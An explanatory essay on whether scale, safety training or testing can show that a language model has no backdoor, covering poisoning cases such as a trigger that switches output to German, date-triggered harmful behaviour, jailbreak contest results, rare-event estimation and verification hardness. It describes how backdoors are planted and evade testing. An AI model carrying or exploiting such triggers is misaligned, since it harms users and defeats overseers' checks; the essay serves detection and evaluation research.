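# Why larger models and more safety training do not show that an AI model has no backdoor

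## What a backdoor is and what its absence would mean

A backdoor is a conditional rule in an AI model that makes it do something its owner does not want when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to 2013, before today's language models, when a researcher named Geigel hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and set a specific input sequence to release it. Most concern now is about large language models, which continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and increasingly write code and operate other software.

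Anyone who buys or downloads such a model would like to know that it has no backdoor. They might be reassured that the model is large and capable, and that its developer has given it a lot of safety training. Whether either fact helps depends on what "no backdoor" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different claims.

### A model that switches to German

*Gaperon* (2025) deliberately planted a harmless backdoor in its English-French language models and disclosed it publicly. It inserted a fixed sequence of three Latin words into English texts and continued the texts in German from that point. A different sequence did the same for French. One sample in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) is the blurb of a fantasy novel. It is in English up to an adjective describing a witch, followed by the trigger, and then continues in German with the word for "witch".

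The makers scattered 25,600 such texts for German through a training corpus of trillions of tokens, so that the models met each one once. Then they showed the finished models 1,000 fresh web documents containing the trigger and counted how often the output turned German. The answer was 89.6% of the time for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 98.3% for 8 billion and 99.0% for 24 billion. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. (Some studies are more generous and count a prompt as a success if any of several attempts succeeds.)

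A good backdoor has a high success rate and changes nothing else about the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put the same kind of English-to-German switch into Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights. They also measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so after a similar-looking but wrong trigger. The backdoor did not lower the rate at which the model stayed in English without the trigger. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored model's score never differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point, so someone who tested both in the usual way would have no reason to prefer either.

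Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as a formula. If T is the trigger, x the input and y the output, then the model's output probabilities are

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour (continue in English) and p_t the target behaviour (continue in German).

"Contains T" has to be read loosely, because researchers have built triggers out of sentence structure, writing style and punctuation, as Souly and colleagues recount in their survey of earlier work. Others have split the trigger into small strings scattered over a whole conversation, so x has to mean everything in the model's context, not just the latest message. *You Are the Trigger* lists another kind, in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model. No input activates that kind of backdoor until somebody changes the weights,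 so any statement about a model's inputs has to refer to one fixed set of weights.

### How a backdoor gets in

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system (often built from human preferences) rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, among other things, happens mostly in these last two stages.

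Poisoning means planting a backdoor only by adding or altering training data. It can happen at any stage of training. Souly and colleagues list earlier work that poisoned pretraining data, fine-tuning data and the preference data used in reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the obvious concern because its data includes web pages, which anyone can publish. An attacker who controls the whole training process, or who obtains the finished weights, can also plant a backdoor by changing the model directly, then upload the result to a public repository.

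People who want to check a model also differ in what they can see. With black-box access, they can only send it inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of a commercial service does. With white-box access, they can also read the weights. Even then, the weights may not contain the information needed to settle one of the three claims below.

### Three claims

For a given model and unwanted behaviour, let X be the set of all inputs the model can accept, and let b(x) = 1 if the model shows the behaviour on input x and b(x) = 0 otherwise. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so b needs a threshold, such as setting b(x) = 1 when the behaviour appears more than half the time. It also needs a standard for what counts as unwanted, since answering in German, for example, is correct when the user has asked for a German translation.

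"This model has no backdoor" can then mean any of the following.

(a) No input at all produces the unwanted behaviour: for every x in X, b(x) = 0.

(b) Nobody planted a trigger in the model.

(c) The unwanted behaviour is rare on inputs x drawn from a stated distribution D: Pr[b(x) = 1] ≤ ε.

Claim (a) is a worst-case property, so one exception refutes it. Claim (c) is an average-case property, and it has no definite meaning until D and ε are specified. If (a) is true, then (c) is true for every distribution, even with ε = 0. But (c) can be true when (a) is false, as happens when a model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines an altered version f\* of a function f as a valid backdoor when f\* disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D, but does disagree with f on the trigger. If every disagreement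 counts as unwanted behaviour, this definition makes (c) true and (a) false.

Claim (b) cannot be written as a formula in terms of b, because it is about the model's past. An example from the same paper shows that the finished model may not reveal that past. The example uses functions on strings of n bits that output 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. Suppose someone takes the function that outputs 1 on string A and changes it to output 1 on string B instead. The two functions disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ strings, so the second is a valid backdoored version of the first. But someone could equally well have started with the function for B and changed it into the one for A, and even a complete description of the function would not show which came first. A defender has no chance of winning unless this symmetry is broken, so Christiano and colleagues make the attacker commit to the original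 function before the trigger is drawn at random.

Unlike these locks, real models sometimes hold traces of their history in their weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Recovering such examples can refute (b), but it is hard to see what in the weights could prove it. The developer's word does not prove it either, since, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a person can include poisoned data without knowing it.

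A planted backdoor can also fail to work. The training data of the Apertus models include 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, meant to make the models answer in German in response to a trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the trigger did not work reliably in early tests of the released models, and they suspect that there were too few examples. So (b) is false of Apertus, even though the German backdoor that someone put in its data poses little risk to users.

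### A trigger that no user ever types

Now take a Gaperon model and suppose that no customer ever happens to write the three Latin words. Claim (b) is false and so is (a). What about (c)? Let q be the share of inputs from D that contain the trigger, s the attack success rate, and r the rate of the unwanted behaviour on inputs without the trigger. Then

Pr[b(x) = 1] = q·s + (1 − q)·r.

When q = 0, the backdoor adds nothing to the sum, so the model satisfies (c) exactly as well as a clean model with the same r. If one input in a billion contains the trigger and s is 0.99, the backdoor adds about one billionth to the sum.

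Claim (c) covers users who type the trigger by accident, but not the person who planted the backdoor in order to use it. That person knows the trigger and can type it on purpose, so the input is not a draw from D. Claim (c) may still be all that anyone needs if the backdoor only switches the model into German.

A smaller problem with q = 0 is that a backdoor usually responds to more inputs than the exact string its author chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on a fixed trigger and then fed them random pieces of it. In the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and one punctuation mark was enough. Fragments set off the backdoors in other models less easily. For a backdoor like Gemma's, q has to include every input close enough to the trigger to set it off, and ordinary users often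 type punctuation marks.

### A trigger that is a date

Some triggers don't require anyone to type anything unusual. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes pairs of training examples whose prompts differ only in the stated year, with a harmless answer for 2025 and a harmful one for 2026. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of test problems for methods that look for triggers, includes a model that reacts to news headlines from 2023, which stand in for the date a model is deployed.

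With a trigger of this kind, q changes in the formula while s stays the same. Suppose the prompts state the current year, as many systems' prompts do. Throughout 2025, q is about zero, the model passes every test, and (c) holds with a tiny ε. On 1 January 2026, q rises to one and the probability of the unwanted behaviour jumps to s. The earlier measurements were correct, and (c) is still true of inputs from 2025, but the model no longer receives such inputs.

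The date example also suggests that there is little reason to care about (b) for its own sake. If a model picked up the same rule by accident from its data, and nobody planted it, (b) would be true, but users would be just as badly off on 1 January. The rule's history matters for deciding whom to blame and whether somebody knows how to trigger the behaviour, but it doesn't change what the model does.

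A trigger can also pick out people instead of dates. Souly and colleagues mention that it could be a feature of how some social group writes. If that group sends 1% of all inputs and the backdoor always works on them, the model satisfies (c) with ε = 2%, provided r is small, while failing every member of the group. Testers would expose the backdoor immediately if they drew D from the group's own messages, but they would have to think of doing so.

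### A jailbreak on an honest model

The last case involves no attacker in the training process. The developer Anthropic describes a jailbreak as an unusual way "of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Let b(x) = 1 mean that the model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse. If someone finds a prompt j that works, then b(j) = 1, so (a) is false. This holds whether a saboteur poisoned the data or everyone involved was honest, so the failure of (a) is no evidence that anyone planted the behavior. It is also why a search for triggers can turn up jailbreaks instead.

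For this behaviour, (a) is false of nearly every model that people have seriously attacked. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, records universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system the institute tested. Safeguards have improved since. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* documents a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 24 ranked models, so (a) is false of all of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. If D is the attempts of determined contestants, the most resistant model satisfies (c) at ε = 1% and the least resistant does not.

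In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI attacked four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the group found no universal jailbreak for two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, below an estimated cost of $14,000. That is an achievement, and it gives a buyer some idea of what an attack costs. But a jailbreak that costs $20,000 could still exist, as could a cheap one that works for a single request, and either would refute (a).

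A defender of (a) can reasonably object that a jailbreak is not what people mean by a backdoor, but the two are hard to distinguish without appealing to the model's history. Defining a backdoor trigger as a phrase that works whatever the request is not enough, since universal jailbreaks come close to that too. Narrowing the behaviour works better. If b marks only unrequested switches into German, for example, a jailbreak for weapons recipes is irrelevant, and (a) might well be true of an honest model. But (a) is still a claim about every input, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which current models often exceed, already allows about 10⁴⁵ different inputs of just ten tokens.

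## Why good average behaviour says little about rare inputs

Nobody can try 10⁴⁵ inputs, so developers train and test language models on samples and judge them by averages. The argument against treating a good average as evidence that a model has no backdoor takes five steps:

1. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss, a score for how wrong its outputs are, over the training data.
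2. Larger models trained on more data reach a lower average loss.
3. Inputs that contain a given trigger are a tiny share of ordinary inputs.
4. The model's behaviour on that tiny share therefore has almost no effect on the average.
5. So lowering the average puts almost no pressure on what the model does when the trigger is present.

In pretraining, the loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An excess loss of 10 therefore means that the model gave the right token a probability about 22,000 times too low. If a backdoor causes errors this large on one input in a billion, it adds 10⁻⁹ × 10 = 10⁻⁸ to the average loss. With an average loss of about 2, removing the backdoor would improve it by only one part in 200 million. If the loss varies by about 1 from one input to the next, detecting a change that small in the average would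 take around 10¹⁶ inputs.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, takes a small random batch of examples, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that batch, and repeats, so it never computes the full average. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that this procedure may never sample a rare event with a very high loss, in which case the event has no effect on the finished model. If a trigger appears in one input in a billion and training uses 100 million examples, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is about 90%.

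If somebody planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data, the "almost no pressure" in step 5 applies only to later training on clean data. The poisoned examples paired the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, so lowering the loss on them taught the model the backdoor.

The other qualification is that a model uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs, so training on ordinary inputs can change its behaviour on triggered ones as a side effect. The five steps don't rule this out. They only remove one reason to expect it, by showing that the average needn't suffer if the side effect doesn't happen. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

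### A million tests without a failure

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a distribution D and the model passes every test. If its true failure rate on D were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A million tests without a failure give an upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate. That bound is informative about typical use, but it still allows many failures at scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, and three failures per million queries would mean 3,000 per billion. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, and a person or program has to grade every answer.

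If the trigger is a fixed string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it could be any of 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ strings. A 1,000-token test input contains about 1,000 five-token strings, so a million such tests cover at most a billion different strings. If every string is equally likely to be the trigger, the chance that the tests included it is about one in 10¹⁶. A computer that tried a billion strings a second would need about 300 million years to try them all.

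A clean result was therefore practically certain whether or not the model had this backdoor. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of such a backdoor before the million tests should still think the chance is about one in ten after them.

Good test results are evidence against backdoors with common triggers. Testers would soon find a trigger like the one in the small Gemma model, where a single punctuation mark was sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. An attacker who wants a backdoor to go unnoticed in testing will avoid such triggers.

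### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether three failures in a million is good enough depends on how much damage one failure does and how soon someone can correct the model. Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only average performance matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

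Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose the system makes T decisions in a row, any one decision can change the value of the outcome by at most ρ, and k decisions pass before developers can retrain on what has happened. The goal is for the total outcome to fall short of a well-behaved system's by no more than a constant times ρk√T.

The average shortfall per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant, it is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. The proofs cover only convex loss functions, which are simpler than those of neural networks. Only an informal argument supports the hope that the result holds for neural networks too.

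The product ρk is the damage that can happen before retraining takes effect. It is small for Gaperon's switch into German, because a user who types the Latin words and gets a page of German will complain, and the developers will train the behaviour away. Even the date trigger would be tolerable in a setting like this, since everyone would see the model go wrong on 1 January and the developers could fix it within days or weeks. In such cases, the owner needs only claim (c), checked repeatedly on fresh inputs.

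In a high-stakes setting, even one failure is unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Retraining the assistant after such a failure would not help.

The same backdoor can be low-stakes or high-stakes, depending on how the model's output is used. If a backdoor makes a model insert a security hole into code, the stakes may be low when a competent reviewer reads every change and can undo it, but they are high when the code goes straight into a bank's payment system.

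The stakes are also low only if someone notices the failures. Christiano warns that things can still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. If nobody recognises the security holes, the developers have no corrected examples to retrain on, however much time they have.

### When someone chooses the input

The trigger might appear in one in a billion inputs from ordinary users. The person who planted the backdoor can include it in every input, so the same model's failure rate rises from almost zero to the attack success rate.

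If a new distribution makes no input more than M times as likely as it was under D, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of M. Suppose Estonian goes from one message in a thousand to every message, while the mix of Estonian messages stays the same. Then M is 1,000, and a bound of three in a million becomes three in a thousand. Once M reaches about 330,000, the bound is about 100% and no longer limits the failure rate. If an attacker always types a trigger that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing under D, M is at least a billion.

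Users can also search for bad inputs without knowing a trigger. The Alignment Research Center points out that they may put more resources into the search than the developer's red team (the people who attack a model to test it) did. A date trigger, such as the year 2032 in an example from *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), can occur without anyone choosing an input to set it off.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

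It might be possible to estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to appear in tests. Computing this probability exactly is intractable in general, but estimating it is less demanding than proving that it is zero, and even a rough estimate could warn of a problem.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a version of the problem in which the right answers are known. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and had each model always output the token that it rated most likely. They fixed a distribution D over inputs and chose a target token t to stand in for the catastrophe. The task was to estimate

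p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D,

where M(x) is the model's output on input x. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To find the true values, they ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method then got a budget of only 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536. With that budget, ordinary sampling would on average meet an event of probability 10⁻⁵ less than once, and an event of probability 10⁻⁹ about once in 15,000 repetitions of the whole exercise.

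They compared two families of methods. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target token, samples them more often than they would occur under D, and corrects for this by giving them less weight, so an input sampled 1,000 times as often counts for a thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation records the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the target token would score highest. It can do this without finding an input that produces the token. Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

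That ranking depended on the scoring. The score compared a true probability p with an estimate e as

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, which is sensible if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. But an estimate of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling returns zero whenever its search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true values, which nobody has for a model in use.

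Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the score with one that needs no such adjustment:

loss(p, e) = ∫ₚᵉ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for estimates that are too low. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high receive about the same penalty. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula gives the older score. The score is "proper", meaning that an estimator does best by reporting its actual estimate.

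They also built a new estimator, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It starts with activations that resemble those produced by D and keeps the ones closest to making the model output the target token. It then copies these, shifts the copies slightly while keeping them plausible, and selects again with a stricter threshold. If it keeps one in ten in each of nine rounds, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion.

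On the same three models and the same range of probabilities, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The best of the earlier methods was now a form of activation extrapolation, which tended to overestimate the probabilities. The new estimator was less biased, although its errors varied more from token to token. At α = 1.5 it did better than every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the best on the two-layer model. At α = 2 it did worse than that form of activation extrapolation. Someone checking for a backdoor has good reason to prefer α = 2, since the dangerous mistake is to report a risk near zero when a trigger exists.

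These are still toy results, because the test inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, unlike real prompts, and the failure was a single output token. At p = 10⁻⁹, even the "true" values are based on only about four observed events, with a standard error of 48%. The estimator can also reach activations that no actual input produces. Parulekar and Liu call it "not a formal safety-certification method" and have not tested it at the scale of modern models.

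Wu and colleagues estimate probabilities without sampling, in a simpler kind of network with random weights. They describe the distribution of the inputs by a few summary statistics, such as means and covariances, and calculate how each layer transforms them. In one test, their method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, where an estimate from 5,695 samples does worse than guessing zero.

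Training a model to lower such an estimate could make it avoid an event that never came up in training, which would get around step 5 of the argument. But the accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights. Extending them to trained networks is an open problem, and so is extending them to networks whose weights an adversary chose, which is the case that matters for backdoors. Wu and colleagues expect that both will require access to the training history or to the adversary's selection process, and a buyer who has downloaded only the finished weights has access to neither.

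### Why the estimates need an input distribution

Each of these methods starts from a stated D because a probability of failure, like claim (c), is meaningless without one. If D is last month's customer messages and none of them contains the trigger, even a perfect estimator may give a failure probability of zero for a backdoored model.

If D is the uniform distribution over all inputs, it includes any trigger that exists, but Alignment Research Center notes that the bad inputs it includes may be quite unlike the ones that arise in practice. Triggers can also be extremely rare under this distribution. One that requires a prompt to begin with five particular tokens has a probability of 10⁻²⁵, which is 10¹⁶ times smaller than the smallest probability in the experiments above.

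A better idea from the same source is to treat the red team's own procedure as D and estimate how likely it is to produce a bad input, even if it has not yet done so. Testers would learn more from the same effort, because they could distinguish a procedure with a one-in-a-billion chance of success from one with no chance.

Testing a model on sample inputs cannot reveal a backdoor if the procedure that generates the inputs cannot produce the trigger. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically only on an input its testers cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. The center hopes to handle such cases by estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour with whatever information the training process used to produce the model.

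### Whether size or longer reasoning makes rare failures rarer

One could reasonably object that better models seem to fail less often, even in unusual situations. Angell and colleagues tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached. They counted how many requests got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next token, and how many got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 randomly sampled attempts.

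| Model | Most likely answer | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The Llama model with 8 billion weights did better than the one with 1 billion on both measures. But Olmo, with 7 billion, did far better than either, so size is not the main reason these models' results differ. The gap between the columns also shows how much testers can miss when they collect only one answer per question.

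These failures are rare because the model's random choice of words occasionally leads to a bad answer to the same request. A good backdoor fires almost every time its trigger is present, so its failures are rare only because inputs rarely contain the trigger. Sampling a question 10,000 times shows much more accurately how the model responds to that question, but it reveals nothing about a trigger that the question does not contain.

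A model's safe response to a request may not predict its response to the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the paraphrase most likely to produce one, a factor of 300 million.

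They could still forecast the worst case on new questions. Let F(τ) be the share of questions whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is then 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Using 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to estimate F, they predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But both groups came from a random split of the same pool. An attacker's prompt with a secret trigger would not be drawn from that pool, so F can't be used to predict how the model would respond to it.

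The evidence on longer reasoning is stronger. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models used before answering. They did not train the models against the attacks. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of successful attacks often fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. An adversary chose these inputs, so this objection rests on more than average behaviour.

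*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust. But when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, more of it made the models consistently less robust.

Neither result is about planted triggers. Thinking for longer gives a model a chance to recognise that it should refuse an ordinary attack, but a trigger made of three unrelated words gives it no sign of an attack. The model also produces its reasoning with the same weights that contain the backdoor, so the trigger can affect the reasoning as well as the answer.

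*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. If so, it would help little against a string unlike anything in that data. A poisoned model's training data does contain the trigger, but paired with the behaviour the attacker wanted, so the trigger's presence there is no reason to expect a safer answer.

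## Proving that no trigger exists

A proof that covers every input would settle claim (a) without any distribution D. Verifiers, programs that check mathematical statements about a network, already produce such proofs for some neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the task. Someone chooses a set X of inputs and a property ψ of outputs, and the verifier has to show that ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X, where f is the function the network computes. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false, until it finds one or shows that none exists.

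A proof that the unwanted behaviour does not occur on any input the model accepts would show that the model has no trigger for that behaviour.

### Worst-case inputs and worst-case networks

"Worst case" can refer to inputs or to networks. Claim (a) is by definition about worst-case inputs, and a better algorithm won't change that. Theorems about the difficulty of verification are about worst-case networks, meaning the hardest ones to verify that anyone could build.

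A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so it is trivial to prove that it has no trigger, even though that claim covers every input.

### Turning a formula into a network

The standard proof that verification is hard starts from logical formulas such as this one:

(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c) AND (NOT b OR NOT c) AND (NOT b OR c)

Each variable is either true (1) or false (0), and each bracket is a clause. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all the clauses true.

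A network can compute the same thing with ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(s) = max(0, s). When all inputs are 0 or 1, the logical operations become:

- NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)
- x OR y = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1)
- AND of k values = ReLU(their sum − (k − 1))

To build the network, give it one input per variable, a NOT unit for each negated variable, an OR for each clause, and a final AND that combines the clauses. With four clauses, the output is ReLU(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ − 3). There are only eight possible inputs:

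| a b c | a OR b | NOT a OR c | NOT b OR NOT c | NOT b OR c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If an output of 1 is the unwanted behaviour, then 101 is the trigger. Adding a fifth clause, (NOT a OR NOT c), and subtracting 4 instead of 3 at the end produces a network with no trigger, because the new clause is false on 101, the only input that satisfies the other four.

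The same recipe turns any formula into a network only a few times larger than the formula. The network has a trigger exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast verifier for all networks would also quickly decide satisfiability for all formulas.

This argument has a gap if inputs can be fractions, as pixel values can. At a = b = c = ½, every OR outputs 1, so the five-clause network outputs 1 even though no assignment satisfies its formula. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, closes the gap by replacing a with 2ReLU(a − ½) − 2ReLU(a − 1), and NOT a with 2ReLU(½ − a) − 2ReLU(−a). Both expressions are zero at a = ½, and the network's output for a fractional input is never higher than its output for the 0/1 input it rounds to.

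### How hard the general problem is

Satisfiability is NP-complete. Checking that 101 satisfies the formula above is quick, but no known method can quickly decide whether any given formula is satisfiable, and most computer scientists think none exists. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving that verifying ReLU networks is equally hard. Verification stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, according to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

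Anyone who knows a trigger can prove that it exists by typing it in, but proving that no trigger exists means ruling out every possible input. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving several kinds of property for all inputs of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. If every trigger-free network had a short proof that it had no trigger, and a computer could check that proof quickly, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

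A buyer might settle for a weaker claim than (a), that no trigger works regardless of the rest of the input. Wurm proves that this weaker claim is harder to decide. A verifier must determine whether there is a trigger t such that, for every x, the network misbehaves on x with t inserted. For triggers drawn from a finite set of values, as tokens are, this problem is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless that hierarchy collapses, no verifier can solve it with a reasonable number of ordinary robustness checks.

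Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption, no verifier that is always right can be fast on average for every starting network, even after random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 is added to every weight. Networks can therefore be hard to verify even if their weights do not line up exactly. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

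Language models are transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text and give one output, and ask whether any text produces a particular output. No algorithm can answer this for every transformer if texts can be arbitrarily long and the precision of the arithmetic can grow with them. With a limit on length, the problem is NP-complete if a limit of 1,000,000 tokens adds 1,000,000 to the problem's size, and NEXPTIME-complete, which is far harder, if it adds only 7, the number of digits.

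*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) finds that deciding whether two simplified transformers accept the same texts can take exponential memory. But the proof relies on transformers that encode very large counters, and the paper suggests looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode them and might be easier to verify.

A language model in use has a limited context and rounds its numbers to a fixed number of bits, so trying every input would settle claim (a) in principle. In practice, there are too many inputs to try, even among those only ten tokens long.

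### Networks that verifiers can handle

Still, not every network is hard to verify. An annual competition for verifiers includes networks built from formulas, much like the one above. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four verifiers gave the right answer for all 100 of these networks, in under two minutes each. The largest formulas had 100 variables, and a computer that tried a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years to try every 0/1 input for one of them.

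Verifiers save time by calculating bounds for whole regions of inputs at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each be between −1 and 1, and let a network compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

A crude method treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated numbers between −2 and 2, and concludes that z is between −4 and 4. A better method tracks how both depend on x₁ and x₂, and finds that z = 2x₁, which is between −2 and 2. Only the better method can prove that z never exceeds 3.

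If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the region and calculates new bounds for each part. For instance, it may separate the inputs for which a certain ReLU unit outputs zero from those for which it doesn't. Splitting on k units can produce 2ᵏ parts, so the worst case is exponential, but with good bounds the verifier often needs only a few splits.

Proof is easiest when a network has few possible inputs. A 30-bit input has about a billion possible values, and a computer can try them all. Proof is often feasible too for networks that take a handful of continuous quantities as input, such as those in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions.

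Proving that no trigger exists can still be hard when a network has few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all of a formula's variables in the base-4 digits of one input number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment 101 (true, false, true) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, verification time cannot be bounded by the same fixed power of the network's size for every number of inputs.

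A restricted architecture can also help. In a two-level lattice network, the output is the largest of several numbers, each of which is the smallest in a group of linear functions of the input. To check whether the output ever exceeds 5, a verifier can use linear programming, a standard and fast technique, to test each group separately for an input at which all its functions exceed 5.

The table gives results for the competition's winner, a verifier named α,β-CROWN.

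| Networks | Weights | What the verifier had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattices | 17,000 to 67 million | The output stays on one side of a number, for all inputs in a square | 20 proved, 12 refuted |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state of a bounded system | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turning advice, over ranges of five inputs | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
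| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives limited changes to one or more pixels | 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 proved, 77 unsettled |

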